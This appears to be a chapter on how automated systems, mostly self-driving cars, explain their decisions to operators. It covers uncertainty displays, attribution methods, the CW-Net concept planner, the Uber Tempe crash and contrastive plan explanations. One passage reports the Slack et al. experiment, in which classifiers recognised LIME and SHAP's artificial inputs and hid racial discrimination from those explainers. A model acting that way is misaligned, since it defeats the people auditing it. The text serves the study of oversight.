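The operator can act on the last line without understanding the radar filter. Looking at the unfiltered radar picture may settle the question, and stopping the turn is safe for the moment because the ferry is still 15 minutes away. In rough seas, though, the software might discard hundreds of echoes, and a full list would be useless. A sensible rule is to show a discarded item only if a mistake about it would change the decision. In this example, those items are the echoes close to the proposed course.

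A hand-coded filter can record each input it rejects, but finding out which inputs a neural network ignored requires the methods in the next section for computing why a system acted as it did.

The screen should also show how certain the system is, and about what. The National Academies committee, drawing on Endsley's work, separates four kinds of uncertainty. On the ship, the data may be poor because the echo is faint. The software may misinterpret good data and classify a boat as waves. Its projection may be wrong because the ferry turns. The ship's own manoeuvre may not have the intended result. A single figure such as "82 per cent confident" combines all four, although each calls for a different response: waiting for another sweep of the radar, looking at the unfiltered picture, radioing the ferry, or choosing another manoeuvre.

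The range of 0.6 to 1.0 miles on the level 3 screen covers only variation in the ferry's course. It cannot account for a boat the software has discarded, so a narrow range may result from missing data as easily as from good data. An operator should see the list of inputs next to any measure of confidence.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that research on how to present uncertainty gives mixed results. They suggest ranges or graphics in place of bare probabilities, partly because people misjudge extreme values. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99, for example, looks small but changes the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. They also advise presenting military outcomes as chances of success, since people take greater risks when they see a choice in terms of losses. That advice works poorly for collision avoidance, where "98 per cent safe" may reassure an operator who ought to worry about the other 2 per cent. Showing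 a distance in miles instead avoids this problem.

Showing the age of information needs the same care. In one experiment that Bhaskara reviews, software recommended a detour because of dense fog, and its fullest display added that the fog report was an hour old. Participants did worse with this addition, perhaps because they could not tell what it implied. A message such as "Fog may have cleared: report 1 hour old" would at least tell them.

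### Real-time displays or training and review

Endsley and Christopher Miller, also a human-factors researcher, disagree about when operators should receive such information. Endsley holds that real-time displays are more necessary when systems learn. Miller argued in 2021 that operators in demanding military work will be too overloaded to use these displays, so they have to gain their understanding beforehand, through training, planning and briefings, and afterwards, through debriefings and reviews. The National Academies committee reported both positions without settling the dispute.

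Endsley's case is strongest when an update has made the operator's training out of date. If last week's update changed how the ship's software filters radar echoes, a review after the voyage comes too late to protect the fishing boat. Better training would not solve the problem either, because instructors can teach how the filter usually works but cannot predict which echo it will discard on a particular afternoon.

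Miller argues that organisations often bring in automation because people have too much to do, so operators may have the least time to read about its decisions just when they depend on it most. Suppose, again with fictional numbers, that an operator supervises four ships, each of which proposes six course changes an hour, and needs 40 seconds to read the reasons for one. That comes to 16 minutes of reading an hour, which could be manageable if the proposals were spread out. But ships in the same crowded strait will often make proposals together, and three in one minute would require two minutes of reading.

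Preparation can help the operator in ways that a screen cannot in that minute. Before the voyage, the operator could learn that the software tends to discard faint echoes in fog, and the company could require every ship to slow down when visibility drops. Like the airline rule on abandoning an unstable approach, this rule works even when nobody knows what has gone wrong. A review afterwards could compare the discarded echoes with the vessels that were there and show whether the rule was strict enough.

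The two positions conflict less once the information is divided by how long it stays true. The way the filter works stays the same at least until an update, so an operator can learn it in advance. Only a display can show the operator in time which echo the filter has just discarded. It also matters whether the operator has time to read and respond.

| Task | Best time for the information | Reason |
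|---|---|---|
| Supervising one ship, with minutes to decide | Mostly in real time, as Endsley holds | The operator has time to read, and the decisive facts are new each time. |
| Supervising several vehicles that may need attention at once | Mostly before and after, as Miller holds, with urgent exceptions on the screen | Reading time runs out when several proposals coincide. |
| Flying an F-16 when its ground-collision system takes over | Before and after | The system acts at the last possible instant, so the pilot has no time to study its reasons. |
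| Approving a mission plan before departure | Before the mission, in full | The operator can question the plan, and will remember some of the answers during the mission. |
| Supervising software that changes every week | A briefing after each update, and in real time | The briefing can cover only the changes that the developers know about. |

Li and colleagues recommend a similar division, showing fuller information during planning or when uncertainty is high, and brief cues while the machine carries out the plan. They would also let the system adjust the amount of detail automatically, for example by tracking the operator's eyes and adding more when awareness seems to drop. Automatic adjustment could relieve the overloaded operator in Miller's argument. It could also create a new kind of mode confusion, because an operator who sees no reason on the screen would have to work out whether the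 system had no reason or had hidden it.

Showing information only on request is a simpler way to save space, and it works when the operator already wants to question the system's reasons. It would fail for the fishing boat, because an operator who sees a predicted 0.8 miles of clear water has no reason to ask what the radar filter removed. The system has to show the warning about the echo without a request, before the 60 seconds run out.

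## Getting true reasons out of a learned system

A programmer writes the rule that a hand-coded radar filter uses to reject echoes, so the filter can record each echo it rejects. A neural network contains no such rule. Training adjusts the network's numbers, called weights, until its outputs match a large set of examples, and nobody decides what any one weight represents.

An engineer can copy every weight and reproduce a decision exactly, but this will not reveal which facts about the road made the car stop.

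### Why reading the weights does not help

Networks usually spread one piece of information over many internal values, and each value carries several pieces. For example, a car might brake according to the sum of two internal values. The first is the cyclist signal plus the shadow signal, and the second is the cyclist signal minus the shadow signal. An engineer who examines only the first value will find that it responds as strongly to shadows as to cyclists. But the shadow signal cancels out in the sum, so the car brakes only for cyclists.

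A driving network may have millions of values, and between the sums it applies steps that are not simple addition, so nobody can cancel the terms by hand as they could with two values. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a network that learns only to do its task may mix the things people have names for with other information in any arrangement.

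Correlated inputs also make it hard to tell which information a network uses. When a vehicle ahead slows down, its brake lights usually come on while the gap to it shrinks. A network could learn to respond to the lights, the gap or both, and all three would fit ordinary traffic about equally well. The difference would show only behind a vehicle with broken brake lights.

Causes can also interact. If a car stops only when a pedestrian is near the kerb and the road is wet, there is no single right answer to how much of a stop was due to the pedestrian, even for someone who knows the full rule. Retraining can also change weights throughout the network, so an internal value may take on a different role even if the car drives much as before.

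Building a fully readable system would avoid these problems. But according to *What's in the Bottle*, a survey of concept-based models, such systems commonly predict less accurately, and full readability is often impractical for inputs such as images. Researchers have therefore tried either to describe finished networks from the outside or to rebuild only one part so that it works with quantities people can name.

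### Scoring the inputs

Input attribution scores how much each input influenced one decision. For a camera image, the result is often a heat map highlighting the pixels the output was most sensitive to. A bright patch over a traffic cone shows which part of the image influenced the decision, but not whether the network responded to the cone's colour, its position or the piece of road behind it.

A heat map can look convincing without depending on anything the network learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image networks with random ones and compared the new maps with the originals. Some methods produced nearly the same map, apparently because they mostly traced the edges in the picture. Other methods produced different maps, as they should have, so the experiment supports testing each method rather than rejecting them all.

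SHAP, a widely used method from 2017, has a firmer mathematical basis. It adds the inputs in every possible order, notes how much each one changes the output, and averages the results. For the car that stops only when there is both a pedestrian and a wet road, the condition added last gets all the credit, so on average each gets half. If a car instead stops for either a pedestrian or a wet road, the condition added first gets all the credit, and each again averages half. The two cars get identical scores, so an operator cannot tell from them which car will stop for a pedestrian on a dry road.

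### Fitting a simpler model

Another approach is to build a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the network and is easy to read. LIME, introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of one input, records the network's output for each, and fits a short formula to the results. The formula might show that braking became more likely as the gap to the vehicle ahead shrank. It applies only to inputs similar to the original, and a different set of altered copies can produce a different formula.

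The surrogate copies the network's behaviour, so it can produce the same outputs for different reasons. If the altered copies always change the brake lights and the gap together, the formula may rely on the lights when the network uses the gap. Changing one without the other may create scenes that never occur in traffic, and the network's response to such scenes is weak evidence of how it works in normal driving.

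In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building classifiers that discriminated by race on real data but not on the altered copies, which the classifiers could recognise as artificial. LIME and SHAP then often attributed the decisions to harmless inputs. Carmakers are unlikely to deceive their own engineers this way, but the experiment shows that an explanation can fit the altered copies without fitting the real decision. Both methods can still identify suspicious inputs to investigate, but neither can show on its own that an input caused a particular stop.

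### Making the network decide through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first estimates named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's belly, and then uses only those estimates to identify the bird. People have to label the concepts in the training data, which is expensive. Later versions leave an existing network unchanged and train a small layer to translate its internal values into concepts.

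The Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, applies this idea to Motional's planner. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, first described it in a preprint, and the journal Nature published the final paper on 2 September 2026. In the main design, the planner chooses what to do in five steps:

1. It generates candidate trajectories, which are possible paths and speeds for the car.
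2. An encoder, E, combines each trajectory with information about the scene, h, and produces a list of numbers that people cannot interpret directly.
3. The concept classifier, C, converts that list into one value for each named concept, such as "close to cyclist".
4. A new reward layer, R', turns the concept values into a single score.
5. The planner chooses the trajectory with the highest score, R'(C(E(h, trajectory))).

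R' receives nothing except the output of C. Anything about the scene that affects the score therefore has to pass through the concept values.

In a fictional example with three concepts, R' multiplies "making progress" by 3, "approaching stopped vehicle" by −5 and "close to cyclist" by −6, then adds the results:

| Trajectory | Making progress | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to cyclist | Score | Score if the stopped-vehicle value were 0 |
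|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −1.6 | 2.4 |
| Slow down | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.1 | 0.9 |
| Stop | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The planner stops because stopping has the highest score, −0.6. If the stopped-vehicle value were 0 for every trajectory, it would continue. Setting the cyclist value to 0 instead would raise all three scores by 0.6 and leave their order unchanged. In this example, the cause of the stop was therefore "approaching stopped vehicle", not "close to cyclist".

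The table also shows that a designer has to choose carefully which values to display. The planner's chosen trajectory has a stopped-vehicle value of 0, and the reason for stopping appears only in the values of the rejected trajectories. A display that showed only the chosen trajectory would hide that reason.

According to MIT News, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of driving scenes with labelled concepts, and designed it to imitate the existing planner's decisions. Tomov reports that CW-Net's driving performance differed by less than 1 per cent from that of leading planning algorithms.

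The 2024 paper also describes a parallel variant, in which the original planner makes the decision and the concept classifier runs beside it, so the concepts on the screen have no effect on the car. Kenny and colleagues cite LIME and SHAP when they discuss this variant. It shares the main weakness of those methods, which is that the explanation can be wrong without any change in the driving. A buyer would have to ask which version is in the vehicle, because the two could have identical screens.

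### Three cases on the road

The 2024 paper reports three cases with a safety driver. In one, involving parked cars, the vehicle was running the parallel variant. This case can show how concept labels affect a driver's understanding, but it is not evidence that the concepts determine what the car does.

The stop near the traffic cone is better evidence about the driver's belief than about CW-Net. Removing the cone showed that it was not necessary for the stop, but did not show that "approaching stopped vehicle" was the reason. Because there was no real vehicle to remove, a direct test has to change the stopped-vehicle value inside the planner, as in the last column of the table.

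The label "approaching stopped vehicle" may have correctly described what the planner was reacting to, but there was no stopped vehicle on the road. The phrase can mean that there is a vehicle ahead or that the planner is reacting as if there were one. A driver who reads it as a report about the road may search for a hazard that does not exist. The driver beside the cone could see that the road was clear, but at night or in fog a driver might not be able to tell.

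In the cyclist case, the display showed a low value for "close to cyclist" although the car had stopped near one. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, a newsletter account of the Nature paper, explains that the engineers had not configured the planner to receive information about cyclists. According to MIT News, the planner chose a trajectory that would have caused a collision if the backup brake had not intervened.

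The low value gave the driver a good reason to be careful, but it did not explain the stop. Investigators found the backup brake only through later analysis. The value could also have been low because the planner received the cyclist's position but did not use it, or because the concept classifier failed to recognise the cyclist in the planner's internal values. A driver cannot tell from the screen which explanation is correct, though all of them justify caution.

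Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking and the car can identify which one. The cyclist case shows that this is not true of the whole car, but only of braking controlled by the planner's own choice. Motional also deployed CW-Net with Lab2Car, a software wrapper that sits after the planner. *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) describes the wrapper as converting a rough trajectory from any planner into one that is safe, comfortable and physically possible. If the wrapper slows the car more than the planner's trajectory would have, the reason lies in the wrapper's calculations, not in a concept value.

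### What the human studies measured

A 120-participant study in the first preprint tested whether explanations would change the beliefs of people who had not driven the car. Average agreement with the safety driver's mistaken belief was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them. This difference is substantial, but lower agreement with a mistaken belief does not show that participants held the correct one.

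In the same paper, Kenny and colleagues dropped a fourth road event from the main results because its explanation proved to be wrong, but that explanation still shifted people's beliefs. Part of the effect in the other cases may therefore have come from people's willingness to accept what the screen showed, as in the studies of empty explanations that the National Academies committee reviewed.

Asking people to predict the car's behaviour is a better test, since a persuasive but false explanation should lead to wrong predictions. The Nature paper used such tests. According to The Rundown, one online study involved 9 experts from Motional and 30 non-experts, and another analysed 99 participants and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. This comparison was useful because a group given no information might have done worse merely for having less to look at.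 Participants predicted the car's behaviour better with concepts, including in surprising events.

These participants watched recordings, and a person was driving the car in the clips from public roads. They did not have to keep watch for hours or take over within a second or two. Nobody has shown that CW-Net reduces crashes, and on their project page the researchers call it a proof of concept with limited scenarios and one type of planner. They also report that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the screen.

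### Do the concepts mean what their names say?

Kenny told MIT News that CW-Net is "causally faithful" and that this provides "certain guarantees" about its explanations. The main design guarantees that the numbers in the concept layer determine which trajectory the planner chooses. But the number called "approaching stopped vehicle" may not accurately measure whether the car is approaching a stopped vehicle, because people chose the name and training made the number fit it more or less well.

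In the 2024 version, the fit was poor. Precision was 23 per cent, so when the classifier marked a concept as present, it was absent about three times in four. For some concepts, precision was as low as zero. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real cases that the classifier found, was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Rundown reports that the supplementary results of the final paper also show errors in classifying concepts.

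Precision is low partly because the concepts are rare. If a concept were present in 2 per cent of examples, random guesses would be right 2 per cent of the time, so 23 per cent would be a large improvement. An engineer could learn something from such labels over thousands of scenes, but a safety driver who sees one label during one stop cannot average out the errors.

The planner nevertheless ranked trajectories with 94 to 95 per cent accuracy in the same tests. One possible reason is that a value can help rank trajectories even if it gives poor yes-or-no answers. A value of 0.4 for one trajectory and 0.2 for another may reflect a real difference in danger, although neither counts as a positive label. Alternatively, the values may have contained information about the scene that was unrelated to their names.

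Researchers call this leakage. Almudévar and colleagues explain that training a value to predict a concept makes it contain information about that concept, but does not stop it from containing other information. In the worst case, a single value could encode the whole input and still predict "close to cyclist" well. Changing that value would then change much more than the planner's response to the cyclist. Moreau (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, distinguishes leakage in which a concept's value contains extra information about the task from leakage in which it contains information about another concept.

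A planner could drive well even if its concepts were meaningless. Suppose it needs two internal values, a = 0.7 and b = 0.2, and a concept layer replaces them with their sum, 0.9, and their difference, 0.5. The next layer can recover a as (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 and b as (0.9 − 0.5) / 2. If someone named the sum "close to cyclist" and the difference "approaching stopped vehicle", the car would drive exactly as before, but every explanation using those names would be nonsense.

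Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, prove a general form of this result and confirm in experiments on images that random concepts can achieve competitive accuracy. Their proof assumes that a network's internal values vary in only m independent directions, which may be far fewer than the number of values. If so, m random concepts can be enough to reconstruct everything the final layer needs. CW-Net learned its concepts from labels rather than choosing them at random, so the proof does not show that its explanations are meaningless. It does show that good driving does not establish that the concepts are meaningful, so the difference of less than 1 per cent that Tomov reports is no evidence of faithfulness.

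Schmalwasser and colleagues also identify two ways honest attempts to train concepts can fail. One is that the training examples may look different from the scenes in which the system works. For instance, a classifier that learned "stopped vehicle" on city streets may respond to something else on an empty test track. To estimate this risk, the researchers train a simple program to tell the two sets of images apart. If it can do this easily, the concepts are less likely to work in the new scenes.

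The labels may also contain consistent mistakes. Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, but if a labelling program always marks "sky" and "clouds" together, the network learns to treat them as one thing. If labels for driving scenes marked every vehicle beside the kerb as stopped, the value called "approaching stopped vehicle" might measure how close a vehicle is to the kerb.

Designers can reduce leakage by passing only yes or no for each concept to the final layer, which leaves little room for other information. Almudévar and colleagues propose a less restrictive method that penalises a value during training for containing anything that its concept label could not predict. With either method, a system can perform worse when the named concepts do not cover everything the task requires. Good driving depends on much more than a short list of phrases can describe, so a planner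 may need either some leakage or many more concepts to drive well. Researchers still disagree about how harmful leakage is, judging by the titles of two 2026 papers, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* and *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*.

Even if its concepts were perfectly accurate, CW-Net could show that "approaching stopped vehicle" was high but not why, because the encoder and classifier that produced the value are ordinary neural networks, with all the difficulties described above. For the stop near the cone, Tomov attributes the phantom vehicle to the planner's past training data. This is an engineer's conclusion about the source of the mistake, and it does not identify which feature of the scene triggered it. Without knowing that feature, a driver cannot predict where the next phantom will appear.

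### Checking an explanation by experiment

The test of removing the cone applies to any explanation that names a cause, however it was produced, including the reasoning text that language models write. Engineers can change the named cause on a track, in a simulator or by rerunning the software on altered recordings.

1. Repeat the original situation without changing anything, and count how often the behaviour occurs.
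2. Turn the explanation into a prediction and write it down. "It stops because of the cone" becomes "without the cone, it will drive past".
3. Change the named factor and keep everything else the same. The new scene should still be one that could occur in real traffic.
4. Observe the planner's choice and the car's movement separately, and record whether another component intervened.
5. Change something the explanation does not mention, such as a bin on the pavement. If this has the same effect, the explanation has missed something.
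6. If removing the named factor has no effect, remove it together with other suspected causes. When either of two causes is enough for a stop, removing one will not prevent it.

The count in step 1 determines how many runs the test needs. Suppose a car stops near a cone on 6 runs out of 10. If someone removes the cone and the car drives past once, that is weak evidence that the cone caused the stops, because the car drove past on 40 per cent of runs with the cone there. Five passes in a row would be much stronger evidence, since they would happen only about once in a hundred tries if removing the cone made no difference.

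Applied to the Motional cases, the procedure gives these tests:

| Explanation | Change | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The car stopped because of the cone. | Remove the cone. | The car still stops. |
| The planner stopped because its stopped-vehicle value was high. | Replay the scene with the value set to 0. | The planner still chooses to stop. |
| The planner takes the cyclist into account. | Replay the scene with and without the cyclist. | The planner chooses the same trajectory both times. |
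| The backup brake stopped the car. | Switch the brake off in a simulator. | The simulated car still stops. |

Setting an internal value to 0 needs more care than removing a cone. If the value leaks, meaning it carries information beyond what its name describes, setting it to 0 removes that information too. The test can then show that the value affected the decision even though its name is wrong.

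To check the label, engineers can put a real stopped vehicle on the track, then remove it, and see whether the value rises and falls accordingly. They can then try objects that a faulty classifier might confuse with a vehicle, such as a large bin. They could also compare how the planner responds to the phantom vehicle and to a real one. If it brakes at a similar distance and speed for both, the label describes its reaction to the phantom reasonably well, even though the road is empty.

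A safety driver cannot run these tests in traffic, so engineers have to run them beforehand and repeat them after each retraining.

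## Explaining why a system did not act

If a car stops near a traffic cone, an investigator can test whether the cone explains the stop by removing it and checking whether the car still stops. This works because the stop happens at a definite time and place. A failure to brake has no such moment, so the investigator first has to decide when the car should have braked.

People also seem to ask about omissions less often than about actions. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people plans that software had produced and collected 168 questions. In 75 of them, participants asked why the plan included an action, and in only 17 why it left one out, even though any plan leaves out far more actions than it includes.

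### Five kinds of omission

A car that keeps driving towards a pedestrian may do so for any of five reasons, which look alike to the driver:

| Kind of omission | What happened inside the car | Evidence an engineer could find in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Not detected | The software had no record of the pedestrian. | The list of detected objects has no entry at the pedestrian's position. |
| Detected but discounted | The software recorded the pedestrian but treated them as irrelevant. | There is an entry, with a wrong label or a harmless predicted path. |
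| Considered and rejected | The planner compared braking with driving on and preferred driving on. | Braking appears among the options with a worse score. |
| Blocked | Another rule or component prevented or delayed the braking. | The log contains a need or command to brake, but the brakes did not move. |
| Switched off or outside its limits | The function that would have braked was not running, or its designers had not built it for such a situation. | The status record shows the function as off, or the conditions fall outside its specification. |

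A repair for one kind of inaction does not fix the others. A better camera, for example, will not help if a rule is blocking the brakes. One component's action can also hide another's failure to act, as when the backup brake stopped Motional's car for a cyclist whom the planner had disregarded. Operators may also be unable to tell why a software agent skipped a step in its task.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

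On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph with one operator on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

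| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | The radar detected her. The operator had just looked down. |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Not moving | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between not moving and along the left lane | |
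| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her was no longer possible. A one-second delay in braking began, without an alert. |
| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The operator looked up. |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The delay ended. An alert sounded, and the software planned to slow down gradually. |
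| 0.02 | | | The operator turned the wheel. |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly beforehand, but only because the software was preparing for a right turn at the next junction. An operator could have mistaken the slowing for a reaction to her.

She walked steadily across the road, but the software could not work out where she was going. It predicted an object's movement partly from its previous positions, but discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's label, as it did repeatedly with her. It assumed that unknown objects would stay where they were, and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian, which it never did with her.

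The braking delay was deliberate. Uber's designers defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s², about 0.7 g, or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that false detections might otherwise have caused extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. After the delay, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. The designers had not programmed it to brake hard to lessen an unavoidable impact.

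Four of the five kinds of omission therefore contributed:

- Detected but discounted: from 5.6 until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software placed her outside the car's path.
- Blocked: from 1.2 until 0.2 seconds, the delay held back the brakes.
- Considered and rejected: at 0.2 seconds, the software ruled out its hardest braking because it could no longer prevent the crash.
- Switched off or outside its limits: Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brake were off. The road, speed and weather were within Uber's limits for testing, but the software had no explicit provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

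The remaining explanation, that the car had not detected her, is probably what a witness would have guessed, and it is wrong.

Of these causes, the discounting did the most harm. Only 1.2 seconds remained before impact when the software recognised the emergency, but braking that builds at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach the car's limit of 7 m/s². Removing the delay alone would have reduced the impact speed, but the car still could not have reached that limit in time.

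Uber had switched off the Volvo functions because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's movement. Volvo's warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and its automatic brake would have avoided hitting her in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

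### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she was looking down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond. The NTSB also found that the operator's knowledge of the system was not a factor, so a clearer manual would not have saved the woman.

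Uber's management of its testing also contributed to the crash. About five months earlier, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The division had no dedicated safety manager. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators regularly met people crossing outside crosswalks, so the danger was foreseeable. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to counter their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the woman's crossing, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

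The car's tablet showed the route and the car's movement but not what the software had detected. Uber expected operators to intervene when a collision was imminent, but even an attentive operator who saw the woman could not have told whether the car was about to brake for her. Waiting to find out would have used up much of the two to four seconds.

An alert at the start of the braking delay would have sounded only about 0.2 seconds before the operator looked up anyway. To help much, a warning would have had to come earlier, before the software identified the woman as a hazard.

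### What an operator can infer from silence

Operators learn from experience to treat a system's silence as a sign of safety, and they are usually right. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much silence should reassure them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hazard requiring action appears in 1 per cent of ten-second periods. A working detector misses 5 per cent of hazards. There is also a 2 per cent chance that the detector has failed without any sign, in which case it never sounds an alert. For simplicity, assume there are no false alerts.

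In 100,000 periods there will be 1,000 hazards. The detector will have failed during 20 of them, and it will miss 5 per cent of the other 980, which is 49. So 69 hazards pass in silence, along with all 99,000 periods that contain no hazard. The chance of a hazard when no alert sounds is 69 / 99,069, or about 0.07 per cent. In general, with hazard rate h, miss rate m and failure chance f:

P(hazard, given silence) = h × s / (h × s + 1 − h), where s = f + (1 − f) × m

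If the system also has a "working and watching" light that stays on only while the detector is functioning, f becomes 0 when the light is on. When the light is off, the detector's silence carries no information and the risk returns to h.

| Situation | Chance of a hazard before considering the silence | Silence, no status light | Silence, light on | Silence, light off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road, 2% chance of failure | 1% | 0.07% | 0.05% | 1% |
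| Ordinary road, 30% chance of failure | 1% | 0.34% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Operator sees what may be a pedestrian, 2% chance of failure | 50% | 6.5% | 4.8% | 50% |
| Operator sees what may be a pedestrian, 30% chance of failure | 50% | 25% | 4.8% | 50% |

With a reliable detector, the light adds little while it is on. It is mainly useful when it goes out, because the operator then knows that the risk on an ordinary road is 20 times higher than a moment ago. The light is useful whether it is on or off if the detector is unreliable. But even in the best case in the table, an operator who sees a possible pedestrian faces a 4.8 per cent chance that the pedestrian is real and the car will not brake, which is far too high to justify driving on.

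The first row also helps explain complacency. Sixty-nine silent hazards in 100,000 ten-second periods is about one every four hours of driving, so an operator could finish many trips without encountering one. The operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times.

The calculation assumes that the operator and the detector make mistakes independently. Darkness or fog may cause both to make mistakes at once, which makes silence less informative than the table indicates. The light can also be wrong, just as the altimeter on flight 1951 marked a false height as valid.

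A light showing that Uber's system was working would have stayed on throughout the Tempe trip, because the system reported no sensor or system failure. Its errors count toward the miss rate m, which covers everything that can go wrong while a detector is running normally. A display can reveal those errors only if it shows how the software is treating particular objects.

### Silent failures in a driving simulator

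Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested displays of this kind with 48 drivers. The simulated car steered and controlled its own speed but required constant supervision, and it sometimes failed to respond to a hazard without sounding an alarm. Each driver used one of four interfaces, by day or by night:

- no added information;
- coloured boxes and labels around the objects that the car had detected;
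- a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for its stopping distance;
- both the boxes and the planned path.

Every driver encountered six silent failures. In three, the hazard was in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three, it was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. Depending on the interface, a failure appeared as a missing box around the hazard, a planned path running straight through it, or both.

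If the display draws a box around everyone on the street except one pedestrian, the software has probably not detected that person. In Tempe, though, the software had detected the woman, so a box would presumably have appeared around her and might have reassured the operator. A planned path continuing up the road would have been the better clue that the car was not set to slow for her.

Drivers took over successfully in 186 of the 218 events in the researchers' summary (about 85 per cent), with an average of 1.1 seconds to spare. Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their situation awareness 0.61 points higher than those who saw no added information, on a scale where the average was 5.2. They also rated it 0.45 points higher than drivers who saw both the boxes and the planned path, perhaps because the combined display was too cluttered. The planned path had a larger effect on trust than the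 boxes. It raised trust by 15.5 points when shown alone and by 20.8 when shown with the boxes, against an overall average of 45.7.

The increase in trust may not be a benefit, since drivers rated the car after it had failed. A display that makes people trust a failing car more could lead them to rely on it too much.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays helped drivers take over by improving their awareness. In their statistical model, all three displays had this indirect effect on success, estimated at 0.43 for boxes, 0.33 for the path and 0.21 for both together. No display had a significant direct effect. Adding the direct and indirect estimates gives about 0.44 for boxes, 0.19 for both together and almost exactly zero for the path alone. These totals modestly support boxes as an aid to taking over, but do not support the path.

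The evidence for the indirect effect is also weakened because drivers rated their awareness after each event. A driver who had just avoided a pedestrian could report high awareness because of that success. The researchers acknowledge this bias. With 12 drivers per interface, the experiment had only a 43 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display.

Darkness and hidden hazards had clearer effects on performance. Drivers took over 0.59 seconds later at night, and 1.06 seconds earlier when the hazard was in plain view. The paper reports lower awareness at night in its results but higher awareness in its discussion, so its proposed "night-time vigilance effect" needs a second study. The 85 per cent success rate is unlikely to carry over to ordinary driving, because these drivers had practised a silent failure beforehand and then met six in one session.

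### Asking a planner for the missing action

An operator with minutes to spare, or an investigator afterwards, can ask for a contrastive explanation, which answers "why this and not that?" by comparing the chosen action with a named alternative. For software that builds plans from an explicit list of actions and rules, Krarup and colleagues describe a way to produce one:

1. The operator asks about the missing action, for example "Why did the robot not recharge?"
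2. The software turns the question into a constraint: the plan must include recharging.
3. The same planner solves the problem again with this constraint added.
4. The operator compares the new plan with the original and may ask another question.

In a fictional warehouse, a robot with 60 per cent battery has to deliver two pallets. Delivering pallet A takes 8 minutes and uses 20 per cent of the battery. Pallet B takes 10 minutes, uses 25 per cent and has to arrive within 15 minutes. Recharging takes 6 minutes, and the robot must finish with at least 10 per cent.

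| Plan | Pallet B arrives | All work finished | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: B, then A | 10 minutes | 18 minutes | Meets every constraint, with 15% battery left |
| Recharge first, then B, then A | 16 minutes | 24 minutes | Misses the deadline for B by 1 minute |
| B, recharge, then A | 10 minutes | 24 minutes | Meets every constraint but takes 6 minutes longer |

An operator may ask why a system making deliveries did not recharge first, or why it did not recharge at all, and the two questions have different answers. Recharging first would break the deadline, while recharging between the deliveries would add only six minutes. An operator who knows that the battery is old may decide that the six minutes are worth it. A planner that has to obey the deadline would find no valid plan that starts with recharging, so the software would have to relax the constraints one at a time to identify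 which one rules this out.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) uses a language model to translate between users and a planner. In a pilot study, lay users often struggled to formulate questions, so the researchers added a tool that suggests some.

The comparison can mislead even when the question is clear, because planners often stop at a good plan without finding the best one. If the warehouse planner found only a 31-minute plan that included recharging, recharging would appear to add 13 minutes when it really adds 6. Running the planner for longer partly checks for this error. If the forced plan turns out to be faster than the original, the planner had missed a better option and the operator was right to object.

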